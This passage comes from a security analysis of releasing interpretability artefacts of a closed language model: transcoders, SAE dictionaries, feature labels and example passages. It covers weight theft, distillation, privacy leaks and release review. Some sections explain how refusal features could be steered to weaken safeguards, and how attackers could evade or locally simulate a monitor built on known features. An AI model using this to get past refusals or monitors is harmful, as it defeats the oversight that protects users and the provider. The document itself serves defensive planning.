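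In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described how this fidelity scales to large models as an open question. They also note that the 50% comes from short texts like those used in training, and that cross-layer transcoders copy factual recall and grammar better than complex reasoning or arithmetic. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost everything on the scrambled words was reconstruction error. Copies are probably least accurate on unusual text like this, unless the training text includes plenty of it.

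Ameisen and colleagues can also make the copy match the original exactly on a chosen prompt. They reuse the attention patterns and scaling factors from the original model's own run and add back each layer's reconstruction error. A thief who has only the copy can't do this, since all these corrections come from running the original on that prompt. Even the corrected copy responds differently from the original when an activation is changed. When the team altered an activation in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

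### What the holder would still lack

Transcoders replace only the MLP layers, so a holder who wanted to run the model would need several other parts.

She would lack the attention weights, about 101 million per layer in Kimi K2's configuration. Without them, no information from "river" can reach the vector for "bank". In some tasks, the key step happens in attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The transcoder's latents showed that the model wrote "B" because something inside it had marked option B as correct, but they did not show how the model had picked out that option, because that happened in attention.

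She would also lack the table of starting vectors and the output matrix, which get text into and out of the model. These parts help in interpreting a transcoder as well as running it. Dunefsky and colleagues worked out, without reading any of the texts that activated it, that one latent in GPT-2 small fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They multiplied encoder vectors by the starting vectors to see which words switch a latent on, and traced the influence of earlier words through the attention weights. Liu and Deng's analysis in the previous section needs the same kinds of matrices.

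The holder of a transcoder also lacks the correct inputs for it. A transcoder for layer 50 takes as input the vector that the first 49 layers and layer 50's attention produce from a text. She can feed it made-up vectors and see its outputs, but she can't tell which texts would produce those vectors.

With transcoders for two layers, she can calculate part of how they connect. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one on the same token is

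contribution = earlier latent's value × (earlier decoder vector · later encoder vector)

The second factor doesn't depend on the text and can be computed from the two files alone. If latent 5 in one layer writes along (0, 1, 0) and latent 9 in a later layer reads along (0, 0.8, 0.6), the factor is 0.8, so whenever latent 5 fires, it pushes latent 9 upwards. A secret rotation shared by both files leaves the factor unchanged, but a different rotation for each layer would hide it, with the limits described in the previous section.

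Transcoders don't copy the attention weights, token embeddings or output matrix, which together make up under 1% of the model's parameters. The attention weights of the 60 layers have 6.1 billion parameters, and the embeddings and output matrix have another 2.3 billion. The total of 8.4 billion takes up 8.4 GB at 8 bits per parameter. If outbound traffic were limited to 5 GB a day, stealing the full weights would take 200 days, but someone who already had transcoders for every layer could steal the remaining parameters in less than two.

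Her model would be worse than the original and take more compute to run. Encoding one token takes 0.94 billion multiplications per transcoder, compared with about 0.4 billion in the nine experts that process a token in the original layer. The 18-layer result suggests that her model would also disagree with the original on many of the less predictable tokens. But she could keep training it, so a provider should not rely on a leaked copy staying this poor.

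### Whether the copies would speed up an imitation

A competitor could build a new model with the transcoders in place of its MLP layers. Instead of stealing the missing parts, such as attention, she could train them to imitate the closed model's public answers. In Kimi K2's configuration, the MLP layers hold 99% of the weights, so this would appear to save most of the work.

Signals from inside a model help when training another model to imitate it, a process called distillation. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) gives two examples. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's BERT, was trained to match BERT's output probabilities and to align its hidden vectors with BERT's. Another team started a smaller model from the original's own weights and also aligned the hidden vectors. Sanh and colleagues, who built DistilBERT, found that the copy was worse without the hidden-vector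 alignment, and worse still when it started from random weights instead of BERT's.

Transcoders don't give a competitor hidden vectors to align with or weights to start from in the same form. To align hidden vectors, she needs the original's activations on her training texts, which the provider has kept inside the boundary. A transcoder could show her what a layer does with a vector, but she would have to get that vector from her own untrained attention layers. Starting from BERT's weights also meant starting with parts that already worked together. The transcoders are matched to the original's attention weights and starting vectors, which she would have to recover from the model's answers. That may still be much easier than starting from nothing, but these experiments don't show how much easier.

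The saving also has to be compared with what a competitor can do without transcoders. Tamber and colleagues copied two commercial embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, without access to their hidden layers. Embedding models turn a text into a vector so that a search engine can find similar texts. The researchers sent both models millions of search queries and web passages, then trained BERT models with up to 340 million parameters to reproduce the vectors they got back. The vectors cost an estimated $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere.

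| Test | Cohere's model | Copy | OpenAI's model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, similar to the training texts | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| Average of 17 other search datasets | 52.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

The scores, out of 100, measure how well each model ranks search results. The copies scored close to the originals on familiar text and kept about 89% of their score on other text. An embedding model is easier to copy than a trillion-parameter chat model because it outputs only one vector. But the result shows how much a thief can learn from texts paired with their vectors.

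Such pairs probably help imitation more than a transcoder does. The largest copies used 8.7 million pairs. That many activations from the example model would take 125 GB, about as much as 60 transcoders at 8 bits. Unlike the transcoders, they would include what the model computes for each text. A provider worried about imitation should therefore restrict the export of activations with their texts more tightly than the export of a single transcoder.

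For a set of transcoders covering every layer, an experiment would be more convincing than this argument. The second stage of the previous section's recovery test would work. Gemma 2 2B has public transcoders for every layer, so a team could train two imitations of it on the same answers, one with the transcoders built in and one without, and compare how much text each needs.

### From one layer to all of them

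One transcoder reveals little of the model. It is an approximate copy of one layer out of 60, and its holder can't produce its inputs from text. The file takes 1.9 GB at 8 bits. If the holder only needs to know what the latents respond to, the provider can export the encoder alone. This halves the file, and the encoder can't replace the layer because it doesn't compute the layer's output.

The risk of copying the model rises with each layer that gets a transcoder. Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs at neighbouring points of the residual stream learn very similar features, while those on neighbouring MLP layers learn separate ones. A second SAE at a nearby point in the residual stream may therefore reveal little new, but a transcoder on a second MLP layer reveals another piece of the model's computation and its connections to the first. The provider should track the total number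 of layers covered across all researchers, since ten people with six layers each could assemble the full set. Layers far apart are somewhat safer than a consecutive block, because the direct connections between them explain less of what the later layer does.

Transcoders for every layer should stay inside the boundary. The full set would take up 113 GB, and releasing it would reduce what the provider has left to protect from 1 TB to 8.4 GB. The transcoders copy the model poorly today, but the provider can't take back a released set when someone finds a way to improve the copy. The researcher can still work with the full set on the provider's machines and export her findings.

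Cross-layer transcoders work only as a set, because the prediction for one MLP layer adds up contributions from the latents of that layer and every earlier one. Rebuilding the output of layer 30 takes 30 encoders, 30 decoders and the correct input at each of the 30 layers. For the example model, such a set would be larger than the model itself (see the section on data volumes). Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a set for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. If GPU-hours grow in proportion to the number of parameters, the example model would need about 17,000, which would cost about 50,000 dollars.

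A cross-layer transcoder is also a less direct copy of the individual layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen latents activating one another over several layers, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the original model may use the longer chain. The merged version is easier to read, but someone who has it could not extract the part for one layer and use it as that layer.

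The researcher usually wants a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model arrived at particular answers, and she can do that without exporting the transcoder file. Ameisen and colleagues draw these traces as graphs of latents and the connections between them. After they remove the unimportant parts, a graph often has hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections. At 12 bytes per connection, 30,000 connections take 360 KB, so a one-gigabyte export budget would cover more than 2,000 graphs.

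## What features, labels and example texts reveal

Researchers usually label each latent in a dictionary. A language model typically writes the label from the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and researchers keep some of those passages as examples. At 50 bytes each, labels for 65,536 latents take up about 3 MB, which fits within almost any export budget. Labels and passages reveal almost nothing about the weights, but they could help someone misuse the model, show a competitor what it has learned, or expose private text.

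### What a refusal feature can do

Anyone who can write to a model's activations can steer it by adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while it runs. In the toy SAE from the first section, adding 2 × (0, 0, 1) to the activation (3.4, 3.7, 2) gives (3.4, 3.7, 4), which raises latent 2 from 2 to 4. If latent 2 represented declining a request, the later layers would receive a stronger signal to decline.

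O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this to make a model safer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and held one refusal latent at a high value while the model answered:

| Measure | No steering | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
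| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The model never refused a test question, so the lower scores mean that steering damaged its recall and reasoning. With a system prompt to consider safety, 29% of jailbreaks spread over several messages succeeded, compared with 33% under strong steering and 56% with neither. The prompt hardly changed the test scores.

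Later studies describe refusal as involving more than one latent. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found latents that control refusal in two open chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates latents shared across categories of refusal from those specific to one category. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tested steering on 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Earlier SAE methods either steered too weakly or reduced harmful answers only because the model's output became incoherent. Combining two sets of latents worked much better and largely preserved the models' general abilities, though the models had only 2 and 4 billion parameters.

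Steering one behaviour also tends to change others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared five methods on three families of models and found that social behaviours got worse by up to 76%. Steering refusal often impaired the models' moral judgement, and the side effects differed from model to model. A provider can't count on such damage to deter misuse. O'Brien and colleagues strengthened refusals, and weakening them may damage the model less.

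The provider can't solve the problem by deleting every latent labelled "refusal" either. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken refusals, and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar findings for SAE directions.

Steering changes how a model uses its knowledge and probably adds none. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three open models towards answering "I don't know". On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points. Where a model had answered wrongly but had given the right answer in another attempt, steering corrected 3% to 11% of the wrong answers, and a random direction with the same side effect corrected 6% to 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions,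 so these percentages are rough.

Random directions are an important control because a strong push in any direction disturbs a model. In Kendiukhov's galaxy model, a moderate push along a difference of means repaired 46% of the damage, compared with 5% for a random vector of the same length. At twice the strength, they repaired 89% and 66%.

### Who gains from a published direction

The danger of publishing a direction depends on whether the reader can write to the model's activations and whether she could have found the direction herself.

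| Who has the direction | Can she write to the activations? | What the direction adds |
|---|---|---|
| User of an ordinary API | No | Nothing directly, but it may help her evade a monitor |
| User of a service that offers steering | Yes, within the service's limits | Possibly a lot, and the label alone may be enough |
| Thief with the weights | Yes | A few minutes' saving for well-known behaviours |
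| Holder of a sibling open model | Yes, on the open model | Little, unless examples of the behaviour are hard to collect |

An ordinary user can only send text, while steering attacks generally require direct access to the running model or its hidden states, according to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*. But Barez and colleagues warn that if a provider monitors its model with publicly known features, attackers can write prompts that avoid activating them. This is a reason for the provider to keep the vectors of deployed detectors secret even when it releases other probes.

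A service that offers steering removes this protection. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) describes dictionaries behind a service that lets customers search for features and use them to control the model. If a closed provider offered something similar, customers would probably choose latents from a list. A malicious customer would then need only a label that points to the right latent, even if the vectors stayed inside the boundary. Blocking the obviously dangerous latents would help, but directions that seem harmless can weaken refusals too, so the provider would also have to check the steered model's output.

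A thief who has the weights can compute his own directions. The cyberattack probe in the section on probes took six minutes on one node, and a refusal direction would take about as long. A published dictionary would save him more work on behaviours nobody has thought to look for, because he has no examples from which to compute directions for them. He could also train his own dictionary for a few thousand dollars.

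Someone may use an open model as a stand-in for the closed one. If the provider fine-tuned the closed model from that open model, the two will mostly share coordinates, so an unrotated direction from one may work in the other without conversion. But that person can compute a refusal direction directly in the open model, so they would learn little from the published one.

For a probe, the provider can also try to make steering harder by exporting the linear discriminant instead of the difference of means. In the toy example from the section on probes, the discriminant was (2, −4) and the mean difference was (2, 0), so only 45% of a push along the discriminant goes in the direction of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap for truthfulness. The direction that detected it best steered the models only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, at the same side effect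 on unrelated text. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Exporting the discriminant is therefore an easy but unreliable precaution, and it fails if the provider also exports the covariance matrix, because a user can then convert the discriminant into the mean difference.

### Whether directions transfer between models

Two separately trained models have different widths and coordinates, so a direction from one can't be used in the other until someone has fitted a map between them:

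h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the activations of models A and B on the same text. A steering direction v is a difference between activations, so the offset b cancels and the direction in model B is Mv. A probe w needs a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Its score on model A's activations is then

w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

so Nᵀw is the matching probe for model B.

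Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral texts. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For instance, if the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.97, a transferred one would typically reach about 0.90. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed beforehand, so the gap between steering directions and probes is a tendency more than a firm result.

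Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested 42 pairings of seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their map predicts the activations at each layer of one model from several layers of the other, and they trained it on about a thousand conversations. It outperformed earlier methods at transferring both a hallucination probe and a direction that suppresses refusals, but the transferred probe reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69. They warn that the method could be misused to weaken safeguards. They point out that because it needs hidden states from both models, it can be used only on open models or by a closed model's provider.

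This protects the provider only as long as it exports no activations together with their texts. For the example model, one activation for each of 12,800 texts takes about 180 MB, well within a one-gigabyte budget. An outsider who received them could run the same public texts through an open model and fit the map. A model this wide might need more texts, but a sample approved for checking one probe could be large enough.

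Labels may let someone map a closed model's vectors onto an open model's without the closed model's activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between two models from pairs of vectors that stand for the same concept, then tests it on concepts left out of the fitting. Such pairs could come from matching labels in the closed model's released dictionary with those in an open model's dictionary. The matches would be noisy, because two latents labelled "chess" may respond to different things. A provider can prevent such matching by releasing only the vectors or only the labels. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses the models' output matrices instead, and moved steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. This is another reason not to release data from which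 someone could compute the output matrix.

Even a good map between the two models gives an outsider less than the transfer results might suggest. She still can't edit the closed model's activations, and she could have found most directions in the open model herself. The map only works for concepts that both models encode, so it can't give the open model an ability it lacks. The main risk is that she could transfer the provider's detector to the open model and estimate, on her own machine, which prompts the closed model's monitor would miss.

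### What labels show about the model's abilities

A competitor can learn from a list of labels which subjects the model represents in detail. Suppose 400 of the 65,536 latents in the closed model's dictionary concern organic chemistry. A dictionary trained on chemistry papers would have many such latents for any model, so the competitor would have to train a dictionary on an open model with the same text and settings for comparison. If that dictionary had only 150 such latents, the closed model would seem to make finer distinctions in chemistry, perhaps because it saw more chemistry in training. Some of the gap could be due to chance, since dictionaries trained with different seeds often share less than half their latents.

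Asking the model questions is a better test, because the competitor learns how often the model is right, which she can't learn from any label. Ten thousand exam questions at 500 tokens each, including the answers, come to 5 million tokens, or about $50 at $10 per million.

A model can represent a subject without being able to act on it. It may have separate latents for dozens of laboratory techniques because it has read about them, and still be unable to plan an experiment. Barez and colleagues caution that a sensible description of a feature doesn't show that the model uses the feature in its later computation. In an extreme case, described in the section on weights, SAEs trained on models with random weights produced latents with plausible explanations.

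Some labels do lead to knowledge the model really has. PISCES, a method from Barez and colleagues, uses explained SAE features to find the weights that carry a concept, then edits them. The edits cut the model's accuracy on the concept nearly to chance but left its general abilities intact. So a cluster of labels is reasonable evidence that the model may have an ability worth testing.

The absence of a label is even weaker evidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched all 32,768 features of an SAE for signs of refusal and confabulation (making up an answer). The dictionary had a group of features for the style of refusals, but the strongest features for wrong answers tracked only topic, phrasing and formatting. A competitor or safety researcher who read only the labels would have missed that the model gave wrong answers.

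Labels add the most information where questioning the model fails. For example, a model may refuse to discuss dangerous pathogens, so an outsider can't measure its knowledge of them by asking. If the labels show hundreds of fine-grained latents about pathogens, an attacker learns that a jailbreak may be worth the effort. But a safety researcher might want the dictionary for those same labels. The provider could show her the labels on sensitive subjects inside the boundary and leave them out of the exported file. It could also let her report how many latents a subject has without listing them.

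### Example passages and lists of active latents

Ten example passages of 50 tokens for each of 65,536 latents come to 33 million tokens, or about 130 MB. That is about 1% of a 3-billion-token corpus, but it is unusually revealing because the passages are those that activate each latent most strongly. If a latent detects phone numbers, its ten passages will contain phone numbers. A label can also leak text if the language model that writes it includes a name from the passages.

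The provider can avoid this by training the dictionary on whatever text suits the research, then running it over a public corpus to collect the example passages. Processing 100 million public tokens costs about $50 and would yield around ten examples even for a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens. A latent that never fires on public text gets no examples and no label. The provider should check it before release, since it may respond to something found only in the private text.

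The provider can send the researcher the index numbers of the latents that fire on each token of test texts she wrote herself. For private text, the index numbers are themselves sensitive. There are about 2³⁹⁴ ways to choose 32 active latents out of 65,536, so the indices can carry up to 394 bits per token, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 160,000 takes only about 17 bits.

Image models show that this can be a practical problem. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, kept the largest 5% of the entries in a layer of an image classifier and trained a decoder to rebuild the picture. They scored the results on a scale where 1 means identical:

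| What the decoder received | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|
| All entries | 0.559 |
| The largest 5%, with positions and values | 0.435 |
| Only the positions of the largest 5% | 0.428 |
| Their values, at random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions only | 0.142 |

The positions alone contained nearly all the information. On photographs of faces, they were enough to identify people far more often than chance. The attacker needed similar images to train the decoder, but 100 were enough to beat an attack that used only the model. Positions in an image network also record where things are in the picture, which makes the picture easier to rebuild. SAE latents have no such layout, but they do have labels. If the latents active on a customer's message are labelled "kidney disease", "medication doses" and "letters to employers", a reader can guess the contents without training a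 decoder.

### Traces of the training text in the dictionary

A dictionary might retain something of its training text even if nobody exports a passage. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of memorisation in machine learning, use a definition by Feldman that can be adapted to dictionaries:

memorisation of text i = average performance on i after training with i − average performance on i after training without i

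One measure of an SAE's performance on a text is the share of variance it explains in the text's activations. If the SAE explains 70% when the text was in its training data and 55% when it was not, its memorisation of the text is 15 percentage points. Someone who can measure this difference can also guess whether a given text was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

Usynin and colleagues report that models trained without special precautions are prone to membership inference, and that unusual examples are the most likely to be memorised. Their evidence comes from classifiers and generative models, which differ from sparse dictionaries. In a dictionary with 65,536 latents and 32 active per token, the average latent fires about 1.5 million times in a 3-billion-token run, so one passage hardly affects it. Even a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens fires about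 300 times in the run. A sentence that appears once is therefore unlikely to get its own latent, but a confidential email footer that appears thousands of times could.

The planted-text check described earlier depends on this kind of memorisation. Detecting phrases repeated 100,000 times is much easier than detecting one customer's message, but the release review can test how far the effect extends to rarer text. As with class means, such a test requires the closed model's activations, so the risk comes from people who can get them, such as a thief with the weights or a researcher who can submit texts and see the reconstruction errors.

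### Public, licensed and private training text

The choice of training text decides how much of this matters:

| Training text | Advantage | What could leak | What the provider can usually release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public corpus | Anyone can repeat the labelling | Little that is secret, though web pages contain personal data | Dictionary, labels and passages |
| Licensed corpus | Good coverage of specialist subjects | The publisher's text, and the fact that the provider licensed it | Dictionary and labels, with passages from public text |
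| User conversations | Closest to how people use the model | Personal and business secrets | Dictionary after privacy tests, with labels and passages from public text |

A public corpus is the simplest choice for a first dictionary, but it may represent conversations poorly, as Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts suggested. Public chat data can substitute for private chats. Goodfire trained an early SAE for Llama 3 8B on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Neither these conversations nor the model's own answers to public prompts will cover everything customers do with the closed model, particularly long sessions with company documents.

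The terms of a licence determine whether the provider can show licensed text to outside researchers. A publisher that let the provider train a language model on its archive may not have agreed to let it share passages, however short. The provider's list of licensed sources may also be a trade secret, and a latent that fires only on one publisher's house style could reveal that publisher as a source.

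User conversations need the most care, because the customers haven't agreed to the research and can't check what data leaves the provider. Hoefler and colleagues point out that reconstructions that identify people can fall under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the researcher needs a dictionary trained on conversations, the provider can limit how many tokens any one customer contributes and remove repeated text first, which makes latents less likely to specialise in one person's messages. The provider should also hold back latents that fire for only a few customers. Some of those may represent the rare behaviours she is looking for, so she should ask to examine them inside the provider's boundary.

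## Choosing what to release and checking it first

An SAE takes activations as input, and the closed model's activations stay with the provider. So an outside researcher who has the SAE file can't find out which latents fire on a sentence, check a label against new text, or see what the model does when she switches a latent off.

The file does let her study the geometry of its vectors. In the toy SAE from the first section, latent 1's decoder vector points along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its cosine similarity is 0.6 with latent 3's decoder vector and 0.8 with latent 4's. She can see that latent 1 lies between the other two, but not that it responds to riversides. In a real dictionary, she could map clusters of related directions, count near-duplicates, or compare dictionaries from two versions of the model to find directions that only the newer version has. Few researchers want a dictionary mainly for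 this, so she and the provider should start from her question and look for the least revealing release that would let her answer it.

### Five forms of release

The forms run from the least to the most revealing. The sizes are for an SAE with 131,072 latents on the example model.

| Form | What leaves the boundary | Research it allows | Can the provider end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary measures | A few megabytes at most | How well dictionaries work on the model, and how that changes with width or version | No |
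| Labels without vectors | 6.6 MB of labels, 260 MB of example passages | Surveys of what the model represents; choosing latents to study | No |
| Dictionary stays inside and answers queries | About 68 bytes per token of test text | Checking labels, running her own texts, changing activations | Yes, for future queries |
| Full file to named recipients | 1.9 GB at 8 bits | Geometry of the vectors | Only by contract |
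| Publication | 1.9 GB at 8 bits | The same, for everyone | No |

Summary measures include the reconstruction error on each kind of text, the number of latents on each subject, and the share of latents that reappear when training uses another seed. For example, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that anyone can use to plan a dictionary, although OpenAI never released the SAEs. But readers who have only summary measures can't investigate a number that surprises them.

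Providers of closed models have so far chosen to release labels and example passages. With *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (June 2024), OpenAI released its code and a full suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, whose weights were already public. For GPT-4 it released only a visualiser, which shows passages where a latent fires. Visitors could browse a latent for phrases about things being flawed, for example, but couldn't run it on their own text. OpenAI warned that many latents fire with no clear pattern and that it had no good way to check its interpretations, and outsiders were even less able to check them.

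Anthropic had done much the same a month earlier for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It published a paper and a browser for some of the features from three SAEs, but did not release the encoders or decoders. For its later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it published graphs for individual prompts but not the transcoder.

Anthropic also briefly tried a version of the query service. For about a day in May 2024, the public could chat with a copy of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at a high value, and the model kept steering conversations to the bridge. Users could not choose the feature. A service for researchers would let them send texts and get back the index numbers of the active latents. They could also ask the provider to raise or lower latents from an approved list and return the model's answers. With 32 active latents per token at 17 bits each,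 a one-gigabyte export budget covers about 15 million tokens of test text. For most questions about a closed model, such a service is more useful than having the file.

The provider can log every query, limit how many each account can make, and close the service. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses of these controls in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. People can get around the limits by using many accounts. One AI provider reported campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges to imitate its model. Closing the service doesn't take back answers people already have. Both are reasons to give access only to named researchers. Setting an end date also helps, because the provider then only has to anticipate attacks that might appear before that date, plus later attacks on answers already given.

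Brännvall and colleagues note that the provider can't withdraw the full file after releasing it, whether it publishes the file or sends it to a named recipient. A contract can require the recipient to delete the file, but the provider has to take her word that she did. A dictionary that is harmless today could also become more useful to her if she later obtained activations or stolen weights.

Researchers routinely publish sparse dictionaries for open models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, lists releases for GPT-2 small that start with an OpenAI sparse autoencoder from December 2023 and continue to November 2026. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Goodfire's release for Llama 3.3 70B also include complete dictionaries. These are weak precedents for a closed model, because a developer that has published its weights has nothing left to protect by withholding a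 dictionary. No provider appears to have released a complete dictionary for a closed model.

### The airlock

Hospitals and health agencies have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They let researchers analyse patient records in trusted research environments, which are secure platforms where everything is checked before it leaves. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi et al., 2021) describes how these environments control the "Five Safes" of people, projects, settings, data and outputs. In a dictionary project, these are the vetted researcher, the agreed question, the boundary, the training text and the exported file.

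Staff at these environments can read a table or a graph and judge whether it exposes a patient, but they can't read a trained model. Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 British and 6 foreign environments and found no mature process for checking one. Some relied on manual checks that were probably unsuitable. The people who do the checking often know little about machine learning, and a model file can contain hidden information that a table has no room for.

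Brännvall and colleagues call the checkpoint an airlock, and the release review works the same way. An output comes from inside, where the operator knows who has access and what they can do, and it either leaves with a record of the review or goes back for changes. The reviewers have to consider what the recipients could do with the output, not just the people inside. If one researcher will keep the file under controls like the provider's, they can assume her knowledge and equipment, but if she may publish it, they have to consider what anyone could do with it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, made a similar distinction in draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. A dictionary that passed review for one researcher therefore needs a new review before she may share it.

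The reviewers can draw on three types of evidence:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example for a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A mathematical limit that holds for every attacker | A 1.9 GB file can't contain more than 1.9 GB of weights |
| Empirical | What a particular attack achieved | An attempt to pick out the passages used in training |
| Indirect | Grounds for a judgement, with no measurement | Documents on the text, the settings and the training |

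The standard formal protection for training text is differential privacy. The training program limits each person's influence and adds random noise, so that the finished dictionary would be almost equally likely without that person's text. The strength of the guarantee depends on a parameter, ε, and on whether it covers everything a person wrote or only single messages. If it covers single messages, a customer who wrote a thousand of them gets much less protection than ε suggests. The guarantee also weakens with each further dictionary trained on the same conversations. Brännvall and colleagues cite advice from the US standards agency NIST that ε below 1 is reasonable, while many real systems use values up to 20, where the protection may mean little. A smaller ε requires more noise, which would probably do most damage to a dictionary's rare latents, so few providers would choose a small ε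 unless the text was very sensitive.

Differential privacy doesn't protect the weights, because the activations of every text depend on them. It also doesn't stop anyone from using a refusal direction. Health-data reviewers check whether the output could identify patients, and a model provider has to extend these methods to cover its weights and safeguards.

### Who reviews, and what they decide in advance

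The provider's reviewers should include someone who knows the model's architecture, someone responsible for privacy, and someone who works on misuse. None of them should belong to the team that trained the dictionary or wants it released. The group also needs an outside member, because a provider could block an embarrassing dictionary and cite security as the reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards for auditors that would suit this person, including disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods before moving between the company and the auditor. The outsider could read the sensitive evidence on site under a nondisclosure agreement. If the provider refuses the release, the outsider could publicly confirm that the refusal rests on one of the agreed questions, without giving details.

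The reviewers and the researcher settle those questions before training begins. Otherwise, as Brännvall and colleagues point out, reviewers who can choose among several attacks or thresholds after seeing the results are more likely to get a favourable answer by chance. Deciding early also stops the provider from inventing a new objection once it has seen the latents. For the example model, the list could be:

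| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the file contain anything besides the agreed matrices? | Write a new file from the matrices alone |
| Do any vectors copy the weights? | Compare every vector with the model's weights |
| Does the dictionary retain private text? | Compare its errors on training passages and on similar passages that were not in the training text |
| Do labels or passages expose names, licensed text or dangerous subjects? | Search all of them automatically, then read the suspicious ones |
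| Would the vectors help someone defeat a safeguard? | Compare them with the provider's own probes; steer the model and count refusals |
| What have earlier exports already revealed? | Add up layers, directions and coordinate systems across all projects |

The first question catches ordinary mistakes. Jefferson and colleagues list what saved models can contain besides their parameters, such as settings, variable names, optimiser state and, for some kinds of model, training examples. A saved SAE training run might include the layer number and the name of a licensed text collection. If the run used Adam, the file would also hold two extra numbers for every parameter, tripling its size.

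### Screening, then attacks

Attacks can take a lot of resources, so reviewers start with easier checks. Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, requires people who want to export a model to fill in a form with 28 questions about the model, its training data and its intended use. Only one is about whether anyone has tested the model's resistance to attacks.

The SACRO-ML tools automate more of this. In *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe checks that warn a researcher before training if her settings are likely to produce a model that leaks. The environment's staff keep the limits in a file that she can't edit. The tools also detect whether she has changed a setting without retraining, and they produce a report for the people who check the output.

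The second set attacks the finished model. One attack, LiRA, estimates whether a record was in the training data by comparing how well the model fits it with how well other models do, some trained with the record and some without. A "worst-case" attack is trained on records whose membership is already known, which gives it more information than a real attacker would have. Smith and colleagues include it because new attacks will appear after the release, when the staff can no longer do anything about them. The tools support standard classifiers, not dictionaries, but the attacks can also run on saved outputs. A provider could probably adapt them to use an SAE's reconstruction errors.

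The GRAIMATTER recommendations for British research environments tell staff to attack a model using data they never gave the researcher, and not to rely on average results alone. Jefferson and colleagues suggest holding back 10% of a large dataset for this. For a dictionary trained on conversations, the provider should choose this portion at random before training. If it used passages collected afterwards instead, they may differ in date or subject, and the attack could seem to work just by detecting that difference.

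Screening can justify refusing a release, but it can't show that a release is safe. Preen and Smith (2025) stress this in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*. They found that the same settings for models built from decision trees were the riskiest on every dataset they studied, so reviewers can exclude those settings without training a model. How much the remaining models leaked still depended on the data.

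Reviewers could screen a dictionary with two existing rules of thumb. Research environments usually require a regression to have at least ten more records than parameters. An SAE with 131,072 latents has 1.88 billion parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens, so it passes if reviewers count tokens. It fails if they count passages, because the tokens come from only 2.9 million passages of 1,024 tokens, so there are 640 parameters per passage. The GRAIMATTER recommendations also call for a model file to be orders of magnitude smaller than its training data. At 8 bits, the SAE is about 23,000 times smaller than the activations but only six times smaller than the text. Nearly every neural network would fail the first rule, so failing it is a poor reason to refuse a release, but it is a good reason to run the attacks if the text is private.

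### Stating what a test could have found

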